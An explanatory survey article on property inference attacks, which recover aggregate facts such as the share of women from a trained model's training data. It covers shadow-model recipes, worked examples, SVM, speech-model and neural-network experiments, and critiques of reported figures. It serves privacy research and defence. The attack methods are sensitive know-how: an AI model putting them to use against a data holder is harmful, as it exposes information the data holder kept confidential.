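# Property inference attacks on support vector machines, gradients and graph embeddings

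## What property inference is and how shadow models make it possible

Property inference is an attack on a machine-learning model that recovers a fact about the model's training data as a whole. This fact, called the property, is most often a proportion, such as the share of women in a set of medical records or of angry messages in a company's email. The attack can succeed without exposing any individual record. Some researchers call it "distribution inference", and *QuanText* (2026), a paper on sharing text without revealing such facts, treats the two names as synonyms.

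Suppose a hospital trains a model on its past patients' records to predict how many days a new patient will stay, then licenses the model to other clinics. The model doesn't take sex as an input, and the hospital publishes nothing about who its patients are. A rival gets a copy of the model, called the target model, and wants to infer a property of its training data, namely whether most of the patients were women.

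Ateniese, Felici and colleagues first described the attack in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013). One of their examples, similar to this one, was inferring whether a medical-diagnosis program's training records held equal numbers of men and women. Their concern was commercial. If two speech recognisers run the same published algorithm and one works better, the difference probably lies in its training data, and a competitor would like to know what that data contains.

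A hospital with many HIV patients may also want to keep that number secret to avoid stigma, as Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) doubts that this is much of a privacy risk, because a general fact about a data set reveals little about any particular person in it. That is a fair point about the patients, but the attack still exposes information the hospital wanted to keep secret. Domingo-Ferrer allows an exception when all the training data come from one person's phone, because a property of the data set then describes the phone's owner.

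Property inference is easy to confuse with other attacks on training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular patient's record was in the training set. In attribute inference, the attacker fills in a missing fact, such as a diagnosis, about a patient whose record is partly known. In data reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the records themselves. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of reconstruction attacks, describe reconstruction as a search problem and membership inference as a yes-or-no decision. A few older papers also called property inference "attribute inference".

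### The attack as a game

*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) defines property inference as a game between two players, as cryptographers often do for attacks. Both players know a general population of patient records, D, and two ways of reweighting it, G₀ and G₁. In the hospital case, G₀(D) might be 30% women and G₁(D) might be 70% women.

1. The trainer tosses a fair coin and gets b, which is 0 or 1.
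2. The trainer draws a training set S from G_b(D).
3. The trainer fits a model M to S.
4. The attacker receives M and nothing else from the trainer.
5. The attacker applies some procedure to M and announces a guess, b̂.

The attacker's advantage is the probability of answering "70% women" when that is true minus the probability of giving the same answer when it is false. An attacker who is right 80% of the time in both cases has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while one who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0.

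The attacker needs two hypotheses worth testing, which the definition takes as given, but does not need to know how the hospital collected its records. If the property is a proportion, each record drawn is a woman's with probability α and a man's otherwise, and the two hypotheses use different values of α. G₀ and G₁ can also encode other properties, such as the average number of links per node in a training graph.

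Suri and Evans insist that property inference targets the distribution behind the data, whereas membership and attribute inference concern the particular data set. For a large training set, this distinction barely changes the answer. If a hospital draws 6,500 records from a population that is half female, the share of women in the sample will usually be within about one percentage point of 50%.

A rival who wants more than a choice between 30% and 70% can use the regression version of the attack, which tries to estimate the proportion itself. Huang and colleagues write this proportion as r = (1/n) Σ P(record), where n is the number of records and P is 1 for a woman's record and 0 for a man's. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) kept this definition in their later work on defence, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*.

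*Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) fits this version into the game. The trainer now draws r uniformly at random between 0 and 1, builds a training set with that share of women, and fits the model. The attacker gives an estimate r̂, and the penalty is the distance between r and r̂. Someone with no access to the model does best by always answering one half, which gives an average error of 1/4, so the attacker's advantage is 1/4 minus the attacker's average error. This baseline makes attacks look more useful than they would be in practice, because the shares of women at real hospitals are not spread evenly from 0 to 1. If most are near one half, always answering one half already gives a small error, and an attack has to be quite accurate to improve on it.

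### The shadow-model recipe

The game does not specify how the attacker gets from a model to a guess. Usually, the attacker trains many models on data they control and learns from them how the property affects a model. Ateniese and colleagues described this procedure in 2013, and its outline has changed little since.

1. **Build data sets.** The attacker starts from auxiliary data: records the attacker already holds, with the property marked. The rival hospital has its own patient files, which record sex. From these it draws many data sets, some with mostly women and some with mostly men.
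2. **Train a shadow model on each.** A shadow model imitates the target. The rival runs the training procedure that it believes the other hospital used, once per data set, and notes for each resulting model which kind of data went in.
3. **Turn each model into a feature vector.** This is a list of numbers that represents the model, for instance its parameters or its answers to a fixed set of questions.
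4. **Train the meta-classifier.** This is a second, separate classifier. Its input is the feature vector of a model and its output is a guess at the property of that model's training data.
5. **Apply it to the target.** The rival computes the same feature vector from the hospital's model and reads off the meta-classifier's answer.

For the regression version, the attacker uses a range of proportions in the first step and trains a model to predict a number in the fourth. Huang and colleagues did this with language models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on conversations between patients and doctors. They trained each target model on 6,500 conversations, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. For the attack, they used 14,791 other conversations to make data sets with seven different shares of women, from 20% to 80%, and trained five or six shadow models at each share.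 The feature vector recorded how often words picked by a selection procedure, such as "female", "ovaries" and "his", appeared in the text a model generated.

The attack's accuracy depended on how the models were fine-tuned. The average error over the three shares was between 3 and 5 percentage points when the models had learned to continue whole conversations, including the patient's side. It rose to about 9 points for two of the base models and 13 for the other when they had learned only to produce the doctor's answer. Always answering "half" would have given an average error of 13.3 points on the same targets, so in the worst case the shadow models gave almost no improvement.

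### A worked example with invented numbers

A model with a single parameter is enough to show why the recipe can work. Every number in this example is invented. Let the hospital predict the length of a stay from a severity score x with the rule

days = β × x,

where β is the one parameter. Suppose that women in this region stay 2 days per point of severity and men stay 3, and that severity scores are spread the same way in both groups. The usual least-squares fit sets β = Σxy / Σx², where y is the actual number of days. With a share p of women in the training data, the fitted value comes out near the weighted average of the two groups:

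β ≈ 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p.

The model does not include sex as a variable, but its parameter still changes with the proportion of women in the training data. The rival doesn't know these formulas, so it draws eight data sets from its own files, fits β on each, and gets the following results.

| Women in the shadow data | Fitted β in four shadow models |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.27, 2.34, 2.31, 2.26 |
| 30% | 2.72, 2.66, 2.69, 2.75 |

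The values vary a little because each data set is a different random draw, but the two groups do not overlap. A threshold at 2.5 separates them and is the entire meta-classifier. The rival opens the hospital's model, finds β = 2.36, and concludes that most of the patients were women. To estimate the share of women, the rival can draw a straight line through the two groups and read off the value at 2.36, which is about 64%.

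The example works because women and men follow different rules, so the best prediction for a given severity depends on who is in the data. Hartmann and colleagues call this a difference in the expected label given the features. It is the hardest source of leakage to remove, since a model that fits the data better also leaks more. They show that a model can leak even when the same rule holds for everyone. Suppose every patient with severity score x stays x + 1 days, and the hospital still fits a line with no constant term. Fitting only patients with a score of 1, who stay 2 days, gives a slope of 2, while fitting only patients with a score of 2, who stay 3 days, gives a slope of 1.5. If women tend to arrive with higher scores than men, the slope again shifts with the share of women, this time because the model has the wrong form.

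The remaining source is the finite size of the training set. A fitted slope varies from sample to sample, but less when the severity scores are more widely spread. If one candidate population has a narrower spread of scores than the other, an unusually high or low slope is evidence for that population. This evidence weakens as the training set grows.

### What the attacker sees and what the attacker must know

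In the worked example, the rival could read β directly. This is white-box access, which means the attacker can inspect the model's internals, such as its parameters or intermediate values. Installing a model on customers' own devices gives white-box access to any dishonest customers, as Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) note in *SoK*, a survey that formulates the main privacy attacks as games.

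With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, as with a model behind a web service. The same method works with a different feature vector. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which the attacker queries every shadow model, joins each model's answers into one long vector, and trains the meta-classifier on those vectors. In the toy case, the rival loses nothing by having only black-box access, because a single query with x = 1 returns β. Large models have far too many parameters for one query to reveal, and their outputs give only an indirect view of the training data.

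Both terms describe the attacker's view of the target but don't specify what else the attacker has, which varies between papers. Huang and colleagues use "black-box" only for an attacker with no auxiliary data. They call the access "grey-box" when the attacker also has such data and knows the size of the training set and the details of the training procedure. Other papers use "black-box" even when they assume the attacker has all of this.

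The shadow-model recipe needs this extra knowledge, or at least a good guess at it. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025), which looks for more efficient ways to make shadow models, lists the target model, the training algorithm and an auxiliary data set among the inputs of the generic attack. The toy model shows what goes wrong without the algorithm and the data set.

The attack can fail if the rival's auxiliary data differ from the hospital's. Suppose the rival's own patients stay longer, 2.4 days per point for women and 3.4 for men. Its shadow models will then have slopes near 2.7 for mostly female data and 3.1 for mostly male data, so the rival will set the threshold at 2.9. A target from the original region with only 30% women has a slope of 2.7, and the rival will wrongly label it "mostly women". Huang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attacker's data and the hospital's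 data may differ in the share of women, but that women's records look alike in both, and so do men's. A real attacker can't easily check this assumption.

Experiments can also give the attacker unrealistically good data. In *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) retested an earlier attack that distinguished models trained on census data with 38% women from models trained on data with 65% women. They reproduced the reported accuracy of 97%. When they gave the attacker and the trainer separate records and matched the data sets in size and label balance, accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

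The training algorithm matters for much the same reason. If the hospital used a penalty that shrinks β by 15%, a mostly male data set gives a β of about 2.3 instead of 2.7. A rival whose shadow models lack the penalty will again conclude "mostly women". Ateniese and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, and argued that vendors do not treat it as a secret and sometimes advertise it.

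Later experiments measured what happens when the attacker's shadow models differ in design from the target. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) attacked small neural networks that predict income from census data, trying to infer the share of women in the training data. Shadow models of the same design as the target gave 82.5% average accuracy. Those with one more layer did just as well, but simple linear models gave only 56.6%. Similar capacity apparently matters more than an identical design. For language models, the choice of base model can make a large difference. When Huang and colleagues built their shadow models on Llama-3 and attacked a question-answering model built on the older Llama-1, the error rose from about 7 to about 20 percentage points, the same error as always guessing 50% when the true share is 30% or 70%. For models that continue whole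 conversations, the mismatch hardly mattered.

The attacker also needs enough computing power to train the shadow models. Suri and Evans trained 1,000 models for each of the two candidate distributions as training examples for a meta-classifier that takes neural-network weights as input. Attacks that compare outputs can work with far fewer. In the census experiment by Suri and colleagues, accuracy was 73% with five shadow models per distribution, 82.5% with fifty and 89.7% with four hundred.

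### Attacks that skip the shadow models

Some property inference attacks don't require training shadow models because the attacker can produce labelled examples with the target model itself. One such setting is collaborative learning, where several parties train one model together and exchange updates. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) make the attacker one of the participants. In each round, the attacker receives the current joint model and runs it on two batches of auxiliary records, one with the property and one without. The attacker then computes the gradient for each batch, a vector that indicates how to change the parameters to fit that batch better. After enough rounds, the attacker trains a classifier on these labelled gradients and uses it to infer whether the other participants' updates came from data with the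 property.

If two hospitals trained their length-of-stay model jointly, the rival would need its own patient files and a role in the training, but no shadow models. A gradient reflects the batch it was computed from, so the rival could learn that a particular batch contained women's records, but it would have to average over many batches to learn anything about the other hospital's patients as a whole.

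Embeddings, the vectors that a model computes to represent an input such as a word or a graph, allow a similar shortcut. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs by encoding them, describes an attacker who repeatedly passes auxiliary populations with known proportions through the encoder and trains an estimator on the results. Each encoded record may contain too little information about the patient's sex to classify that patient with any confidence, but the noise averages out over a large enough batch, so the attacker may still be able to estimate the proportion of each sex.

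## Support vector machines and speech models

In a paper posted in 2013, Ateniese and colleagues tried their attack on two kinds of model then in wide use. They attacked support vector machines that sort network traffic, to learn whether the web traffic in the training data had gone to Google. They also attacked speech recognition models, to learn whether everyone in the training recordings spoke English with an Indian accent. They had no legal permission to attack commercial products, so they used free software to build their own models with the same algorithms.

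In both experiments, the attacker has white-box access to the trained model, knows the learning algorithm, and trains a set of shadow models and one meta-classifier. The auxiliary data are traffic records in one experiment and speech recordings marked with the speaker's accent in the other. The results are hard to interpret because the property belongs to the whole training set, while the meta-classifier labels only a small piece of a model at a time, such as one stored record.

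Full access is a realistic assumption when companies sell their models. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models*, point to the online marketplace of the software company Databricks, where firms can pay to download one another's models. They worry, for example, that a shared model could reveal a bank's loan default rate, since news of a high rate could set off a bank run.

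### How a support vector machine works

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes of examples with a boundary. Each example is a list of numbers, x, which makes it a point in space. The simplest boundary is the set of points where

w · x + b = 0,

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Many such boundaries may separate the two classes. Training finds the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples on either side. Those nearest examples are the support vectors. When the classes overlap, the algorithm lets some examples fall inside the margin or on the wrong side at a cost, and these become support vectors too.

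Suppose an SVM separates web traffic from DNS traffic (the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address) by the size of each transfer in kilobytes. In this invented example, the DNS transfers have sizes 1, 2 and 3, and the web transfers have sizes 7, 8 and 12. The SVMSets the boundary at 5, halfway between the support vectors 3 and 7, because this gives the widest margin. Deleting the 12 changes nothing, but deleting the 7 and the 8 moves the boundary to 7.5 and makes 3 and 12 the support vectors.

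A trained SVM classifies a new example by comparing it with the support vectors. The rule, as *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (2022) gives it, is to take the sign of

f(x) = Σ aⱼ K(xⱼ, x) + b.

The sum runs over the support vectors xⱼ, each with a weight aⱼ. The kernel K is a function that measures how similar two examples are. In the toy case, the kernel is an ordinary product, the weights are +1/8 for the web transfer and −1/8 for the DNS transfer, and b is −2.5. This gives f(x) = (7/8)x − (3/8)x − 2.5 = 0.5x − 2.5, which is zero at x = 5.

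Other kernels produce curved boundaries. A polynomial kernel of degree 3 is K(xⱼ, x) = (γ xⱼ · x + r)³, where γ and r are constants. Using it has the same effect as adding products of up to three features to every example and drawing a flat boundary in that larger space, but the program doesn't have to compute the extra features.

The formula for f uses the support vectors, so the program saves them as part of the model. **Anyone who opens a kernel SVM therefore finds training records**, perhaps rescaled. An SVM whose kernel is the ordinary product can avoid this, because the program can sum the weighted support vectors into the single list w and discard the originals. Even w can expose sensitive information, as *Robust Explanations for Private Support Vector Machines* (2021) points out.

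The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), doesn't regard reading the training records stored in an SVM as an attack, since a buyer can do it without special effort. According to the ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, a company that sells an SVM containing people's records should treat the sale as a transfer of personal data. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* explains that the model usually contains only a very small percentage of its training examples. But if someone whose record is in the model asks for it to be erased, the company may have to retrain or delete the model.

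*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes a software package for checking models before they leave secure research sites. The package trains SVMs with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the result. It simulates membership inference and attribute inference attacks, but not property inference attacks.

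Domingo-Ferrer cites the Google experiment in arguing that property inference poses little risk to individuals. But the attacker in this experiment starts with stored records of individual connections, which could well be more sensitive than the property itself.

### The 2013 algorithm

The attack follows the shadow-model recipe, except that the attacker extracts a set of feature vectors from each shadow model instead of just one. For an SVM, these are its support vectors. The attacker gives each vector the label of its model's training set and trains the meta-classifier on the vectors from all the shadow models, treating each vector as a separate example.

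Splitting a model into rows helps because most classifiers need a fixed-length list as input, while two SVMs rarely have the same number of support vectors, and support vectors have no natural order. But every row inherits its model's label, even a row that has nothing to do with the property. For a target with 76 support vectors, the meta-classifier also gives 76 answers, and Ateniese and colleagues offer no rule for combining them.

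Their meta-classifier is a decision tree, which sorts a row through a series of tests on its values, such as whether a connection carried more than a certain number of bytes. They built it with C4.5, an extended version of an older algorithm called ID3. At each point, ID3 chooses the test that most reduces uncertainty about the label. It measures uncertainty as entropy,

H(S) = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of each label in a set of rows S. An evenly mixed set has an entropy of 1 bit, and a set with a single label has an entropy of 0. The gain from testing an attribute A is

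Gain(S, A) = H(S) − Σ (|Sᵥ| / |S|) H(Sᵥ),

where Sᵥ contains the rows whose value for A is v. Suppose a test divides an evenly mixed set into two halves, one with 90% "Google" rows and the other with 10%. Each half has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The algorithm then looks for the best test within each half, and so on down the tree.

### The network-traffic experiment

The SVMs in this experiment separate DNS traffic from web traffic. The data came from a national internet operator whose routers keep a summary, called a flow, of the packets that one computer sends to another. A flow has fields such as the ports, protocol, duration and number of bytes. Ateniese and colleagues removed the source and destination addresses, so no field identified Google directly.

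They selected 20,000 flows that the original target had not trained on and made 70 data sets, all with ordinary DNS traffic. In 35 of them, the web traffic went only to Google's search engine. In the other 35, none of it did. They trained an SVM on each data set with a polynomial kernel of degree 3, then pooled the support vectors of all 70 machines as labelled rows for the tree. (They later reused the traffic data to test whether differential privacy protects k-means, a clustering algorithm.)

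To test the tree, they used cross-validation. This means dividing the rows into several parts of similar size, training on all parts but one, testing on the remaining part, and repeating until every part has served as the test set. The tree gave these answers:

| True label of the support vector | Tree answers "Google" | Tree answers "not Google" |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2,312 | 101 |
| Not Google | 92 | 2,786 |

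The tree labelled 5,098 of 5,291 support vectors correctly, or 96.4%. It labelled 2,404 vectors as Google, and 2,312 of those labels were correct, a precision of 0.962. It found 2,312 of the 2,413 Google vectors, a recall of 0.958.

The paper reports different figures, a precision of 0.954 and a recall of 0.932. These don't follow from the table, but they would fit almost exactly with the reported figures for the "not Google" class if the tree had made about 270 errors instead of 193. They may come from another run of the same test. The discrepancy is too small to affect what the experiment shows about the attack.

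### What the 96% measures

The accuracy figure counts support vectors, whereas the attacker wants an answer about a machine. The 70 machines have about 76 support vectors each on average (69 for the Google machines and 82 for the others). The obvious way to get a single answer is a majority vote among a machine's support vectors. If the tree mislabelled each vector independently with probability p = 193 / 5,291 = 0.0365, the chance that it would get at least half of 76 vectors wrong would be

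Σ C(76, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁷⁶⁻ᵏ ≈ 4 × 10⁻³⁴,

summing over k from 38 to 76. The vote would in effect never fail.

This number isn't believable, because the errors are not independent. All the support vectors of a machine come from the same data set and fitting procedure, so an unusual data set could make the tree misclassify most of them at once. The table does limit how many machines could be misclassified, however. If the Google machines have 69 vectors each and the others 82, there are only enough errors to overturn the vote for two machines of each kind. At least 66 of the 70 votes (94%) would then be right. So the per-vector result would give good accuracy per machine, provided that it held for machines the tree wasn't trained on.

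The researchers' test of the tree makes that uncertain. They describe cross-validation over the pooled support vectors, which puts vectors from the same machine in both the training part and the test part. The tree can do well by learning quirks of particular data sets. If the 70 data sets overlapped, the same flow could be a support vector of several machines and appear in both parts. A real attacker would not have this advantage, because the tree's training data would include none of the target's support vectors. A better test would hold out whole machines. The paper also reports no result for the original target.

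The DNS traffic also makes the tree's low error count puzzling. An SVM always has support vectors from both classes, so some of the 5,291 must be DNS records, and every machine trained on the same general kind of DNS traffic. If the tree could only guess at these records, it would get about half of them wrong, so 193 errors would allow for at most 386 DNS records, or 7% of the total. Either the machines stored very few DNS records, or the tree found a difference between those from Google machines and those from the rest. Such a difference could exist because the web traffic affects which DNS records lie nearest the boundary. Overlap between the training and test parts could also have helped the tree. A breakdown of the results by type of traffic would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give one.

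The web records stored in a Google machine are all flows to Google, while those stored in the other machines are all flows to other sites. The tree therefore mainly has to tell these two kinds of flow apart by features such as size and duration. An attacker could train a tree to do that directly on raw traffic and then apply it to the records inside the target, without training any shadow SVMs. Ateniese and colleagues didn't try this, so their experiment can't show whether the shadow SVMs added anything.

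Finally, Ateniese and colleagues ask whether Google traffic was in the training data, but they only compare data sets whose web traffic is 100% Google with data sets that have none. If 10% of the web traffic went to Google, a majority vote would probably return "not Google". Counting the Google records would be better, but support vectors are a biased sample because they lie near the boundary. In the toy example, web transfers of 12 kilobytes never appear among the support vectors, however many the training set contains. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were strongly biased and that a classifier trained on such data would be unlikely to end up in a commercial product. They expected that attacking real products would only require data sets built around more complex properties, but did not test this.

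### Accents in speech models

The second experiment better tests whether training leaves a trace of the property in a model's parameters, because speech models of this type store averages instead of individual records.

A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of observations produced by a process that moves between hidden states. The probability of each move depends only on the current state, and each state has its own probabilities of producing the possible observations. In a speech recogniser, the hidden states are parts of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The observations are lists of numbers that summarise the frequencies in a short stretch of sound. For each number, a state has a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance, which the paper writes as σ. Training adjusts these curves to the speakers' voices, so an accent can influence them even without accent labels.

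Ateniese and colleagues used 11,137 recordings from VoxForge, a public collection in which each recording comes with the speaker's gender, age range and dialect. They grouped recordings made with similar equipment and reduced the background noise, which makes it less likely that the attack only detected different microphones. The property was that all the speakers in the training data had an Indian accent, and the models without it were trained on recordings of people with other accents.

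Each phoneme in a speech model became one row for the decision tree. The row held the phoneme's name, 25 means, 25 variances and the label "Indian" or "not Indian". The researchers trained the tree on 5,420 rows, half with each label, and tested it on another 1,016.

The tree labelled 90.7% of the test rows correctly, while always answering "not Indian" would have scored 76%. Its main weakness was false alarms, as only 75% of its "Indian" answers were right. It was also very large, with more than 811 nodes for 5,420 training rows. One of the variances, σ₂, appeared near the top of the tree, and its values were clearly shifted between the two kinds of model.

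Some phonemes differ more between accents than others, so the researchers next looked for the most useful ones. They trained 100 speech models without Indian speakers and one reference model with only Indian speakers, then compared the bell curves for each phoneme using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two bell curves with means μᵢ and μⱼ and variances σᵢ² and σⱼ² in the usual notation, this is

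D = (μᵢ − μⱼ)² / 2σⱼ² + ½ (σᵢ² / σⱼ² − 1 − ln(σᵢ² / σⱼ²)).

The divergence is 0 for identical curves and 0.5 for two curves of the same width whose means are one standard deviation apart. (The paper prints σᵢ² under the first term, a slip that probably matters little for ranking phonemes.) They averaged the divergence over the 25 curves, summed the averages over the 100 models, and kept the five phonemes with the highest totals. A new tree, built only from the rows for those phonemes, had only 21 nodes.

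The following table recomputes the results from the counts in the paper.

| | All phonemes | Five phonemes |
|---|---|---|
| "Indian" rows labelled correctly | 220 of 242 | 169 of 175 |
| "Not Indian" rows labelled correctly | 702 of 774 | 137 of 139 |
| Accuracy | 90.7% | 97.5% |
| Precision and recall, "Indian" | 0.75 and 0.91 | 0.99 and 0.97 |
| Precision and recall, "not Indian" | 0.97 and 0.91 | 0.96 and 0.99 |

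For the five-phoneme tree, the paper reports a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.98 for "Indian", and 0.98 and 0.96 for "not Indian". Apart from rounding, these match the recomputed figures with the two classes swapped, so one of the paper's tables apparently has its labels reversed.

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the tests appear to use different mixes of models. If every model contributes a row for each phoneme, keeping the same five phonemes from all of them should leave the share of "Indian" rows about the same, but it rises from 24% to 56%. Precision depends heavily on this share. With the second test's proportions, the first tree's error rates would already give a precision of 0.92 for "Indian", which accounts for about three-quarters of the apparent rise from 0.75 to 0.99. The error rates also improve, from 9% to 3% for "Indian" rows that the tree misses and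 from 9% to 1% for other rows that it wrongly labels "Indian".

As with the SVMs, these figures describe pieces of models, and the property is again all or nothing. Using a separate test set is better than pooled cross-validation, but the paper doesn't say whether any speakers appeared in both the training and test recordings. If they did, the tree may partly have learned to detect particular voices.

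### Later tests on whole support vector machines

Researchers have since evaluated attacks on SVMs by counting one answer per model. In their 2022 work, which also measured the effect of mismatched shadow models, Suri and colleagues trained SVMs to judge from hand X-rays whether a patient was older than 132 months (11 years). The property was the share of female patients in the training data. The attacker had only black-box access and guessed the property by comparing the target's predictions with those of shadow models.

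For each target, the attacker had to decide whether the share of female patients in the training data was 50% or another stated value. Averaged over other values from 0% to 100%, the attacker was right 99.6% of the time with SVMs as shadow models and 99.5% with small neural networks as shadow models. When the targets were small neural networks, accuracy was lower, at 93.0% with SVM shadow models and 94.5% with neural network ones.

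Suri and colleagues also convert attack accuracy into the number of randomly drawn training records an attacker would have to inspect to do equally well. This was about 21 records for the SVMs and 9 to 12 for the neural networks. They saw a similar pattern on census data, where simpler target models were easier to attack.

This is much stronger evidence that SVMs reveal properties of their training data, because it includes shares close to one half and keeps the attacker's records separate from the target's. The conditions still favoured the attacker, since both sides used the same ready-made neural network to turn X-rays into features. In other tests, the attack was less accurate when the two sides used different networks.

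The experiment does not test the 2013 method, because the attacker never looks at the support vectors. Nobody seems to have repeated the support-vector attack with whole machines held out. Later white-box research has concentrated on neural networks, which don't store a list of training records that an attacker could read.

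## Neural-network weights and interchangeable neurons

An attacker with white-box access to a neural network looks for the property in the model's parameters. The simplest way to apply the 2013 recipe is to write out each shadow model's parameters as one long list, which researchers call flattening the weights, and train a meta-classifier on the lists. This works poorly, partly because the neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order, so two networks can compute the same function and still have very different lists.

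The attacker needs the trained model's architecture and all its parameters, labelled auxiliary records, and usually a thousand or more shadow networks. The meta-classifier outputs one prediction per network, so its accuracy is the share of networks it classifies correctly. The decision trees used in 2013 labelled support vectors or phonemes instead. In both cases, the attacker infers a property of the training set.

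### One function, many lists of weights

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the hospital predicts length of stay from the severity score x with two hidden neurons:

days = 1 × ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 × ReLU(x − 4).

A patient with severity 5 gets a prediction of 9 + 3 = 12 days. Swapping the neurons gives the same sum in a different order, so every prediction stays the same, but the stored numbers move:

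| | Input weights | Biases | Output weights | Flattened list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2, 1 | −1, −4 | 1, 3 | (2, 1, −1, −4, 1, 3) |
| Network B | 1, 2 | −4, −1 | 3, 1 | (1, 2, −4, −1, 3, 1) |

Suppose training on mostly female patients tends to change the bias of −4 to −3. The change appears in the fourth position of the list if the network is ordered like A, and in the third if it is ordered like B. A meta-classifier that reads flattened lists has to learn the same clue separately for each position.

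Training starts from random parameters, so chance determines each neuron's role. *Lessons Learned* (2022), a paper on defences against property inference, points out that the attacker trains each shadow model individually, so the models' neurons most likely end up in different orders.

A layer of n neurons has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings. That is 2 for the toy network, 40,320 for a layer of eight, and about 2.6 × 10³⁵ for a layer of 32. Researchers often test attacks on a small network that predicts income from census data, with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. This network has 32! × 16! × 8! ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵³ equivalent orderings, so a few thousand shadow models cover almost none of them.

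Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, write the general rule with matrices. If W_ℓ holds the weights of layer ℓ, b_ℓ its biases, and P_ℓ is the matrix that reorders its neurons, the reordered network has

W′_ℓ = P_ℓᵀ W_ℓ P_{ℓ−1} and b′_ℓ = P_ℓᵀ b_ℓ.

Reordering a layer's neurons permutes the rows of its weight matrix and the columns of the next layer's matrix. The network's inputs and outputs stay in place because each has a fixed meaning.

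The number of parameters also causes problems. According to the survey *Inference Attacks* (2024), researchers say that the size of deep networks makes both the shadow models and the meta-classifier hard to train. Even the small census network has about 17,000 parameters when the data set has 509 input columns. A meta-classifier with one input per parameter and only one or two thousand training examples can easily overfit.

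### Sorting the neurons, or treating a layer as a set

*Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposed two remedies. The first sorts the neurons of every network into a standard order before flattening. The second uses a meta-classifier that treats each layer as an unordered set.

Sorting needs a score for each neuron that doesn't depend on its position. A simple one is the sum of its incoming weights,

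sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ.

In the toy networks, the scores are 2 and 1 for A, and 1 and 2 for B. Putting the neuron with the higher score first, and moving the biases and output weights along with the neurons, turns both networks into (2, 1, −1, −4, 1, 3). This ordering is unstable when two neurons have similar scores, because a small change in a weight can reverse them and swap all their numbers. In a layer of 32 neurons, some scores are likely to be close.

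The set-based meta-classifier applies one function, φ, to every neuron in a layer and adds up the results. Addition gives the same total in any order. A second function, ρ, turns the totals into a guess. Both functions are themselves small neural networks, which the attacker trains together. Berthold (2025), in *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks*, rebuilt the design and sets it out in three steps:

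1. For neuron i in layer t, compute a short vector Nᵢᵗ = φₜ(wᵢᵗ, bᵢᵗ, Nᵗ⁻¹), where wᵢᵗ and bᵢᵗ are the neuron's incoming weights and bias, and Nᵗ⁻¹ is the list of vectors for the previous layer's neurons.
2. Add up the vectors in each layer: Lᵗ = Σᵢ Nᵢᵗ.
3. Feed the totals for all T layers to the final network: guess = ρ(L¹, L², …, Lᵀ).

The first layer has no previous neurons, so φ₁ uses only weights and biases. Later layers also need some description of the previous neurons, because a neuron's weights mean little without it.

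For a hand calculation, let φ(w, b) = (w, b, w × b). The hidden neurons of network A give (2, −1, −2) and (1, −4, −4), which add up to (3, −5, −6), and network B gives the same total. The product is needed to distinguish these networks from one with neurons (2, −4) and (1, −1), which pairs the same weights and biases differently. Its weights and biases also add up to 3 and −5, but its products add up to −9. In the real attack, training finds a useful φ, so the attacker doesn't choose it by hand.

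Sharing φ across a layer also reduces the size problem. In Berthold's version, each φ produces eight numbers per neuron, so ρ receives only 32 numbers from the four layers of the census network (three hidden layers and the output). Each shadow model also supplies 32 examples for training φ₁, one per neuron in the first layer.

As Berthold describes it, the design doesn't completely remove the ordering problem. When φ processes the output neuron of the toy network, it receives the weights (1, 3) and the vectors (N₁, N₂) for network A, but (3, 1) and (N₂, N₁) for network B. Each weight is still paired with the right neuron, but the order of the inputs has changed, so an ordinary φ can give a different result. It has to learn from the shadow models that the two orderings are equivalent.

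### What the set-based attack recovered

In *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs*, a 2018 master's thesis, Ganju compared sorting and sets with a third representation of the network, a graph. All three increased the leakage, and sets worked best. The tests used synthetic data, US census data and MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits. The properties included bias in the data and the training conditions.

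*Inference Attacks* reports a gain over flattened weights of 30 percentage points at the low end of the accuracy range and 27 at the high end. On census data, Ganju and colleagues reached 97% accuracy for the share of women, a result Suri and Evans later retested, and 100% in telling models trained on no white people from models trained on 87% white people. If 100% was the top of their range, attacks using flattened weights reached at most 73%.

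In that stricter retest, Suri and Evans trained each meta-classifier on 1,600 shadow models and tested it on 2,000 targets. Accuracy stayed at 99% for race. Accuracy for the share of women was 62%, about the same as a simple test of the model's loss achieved.

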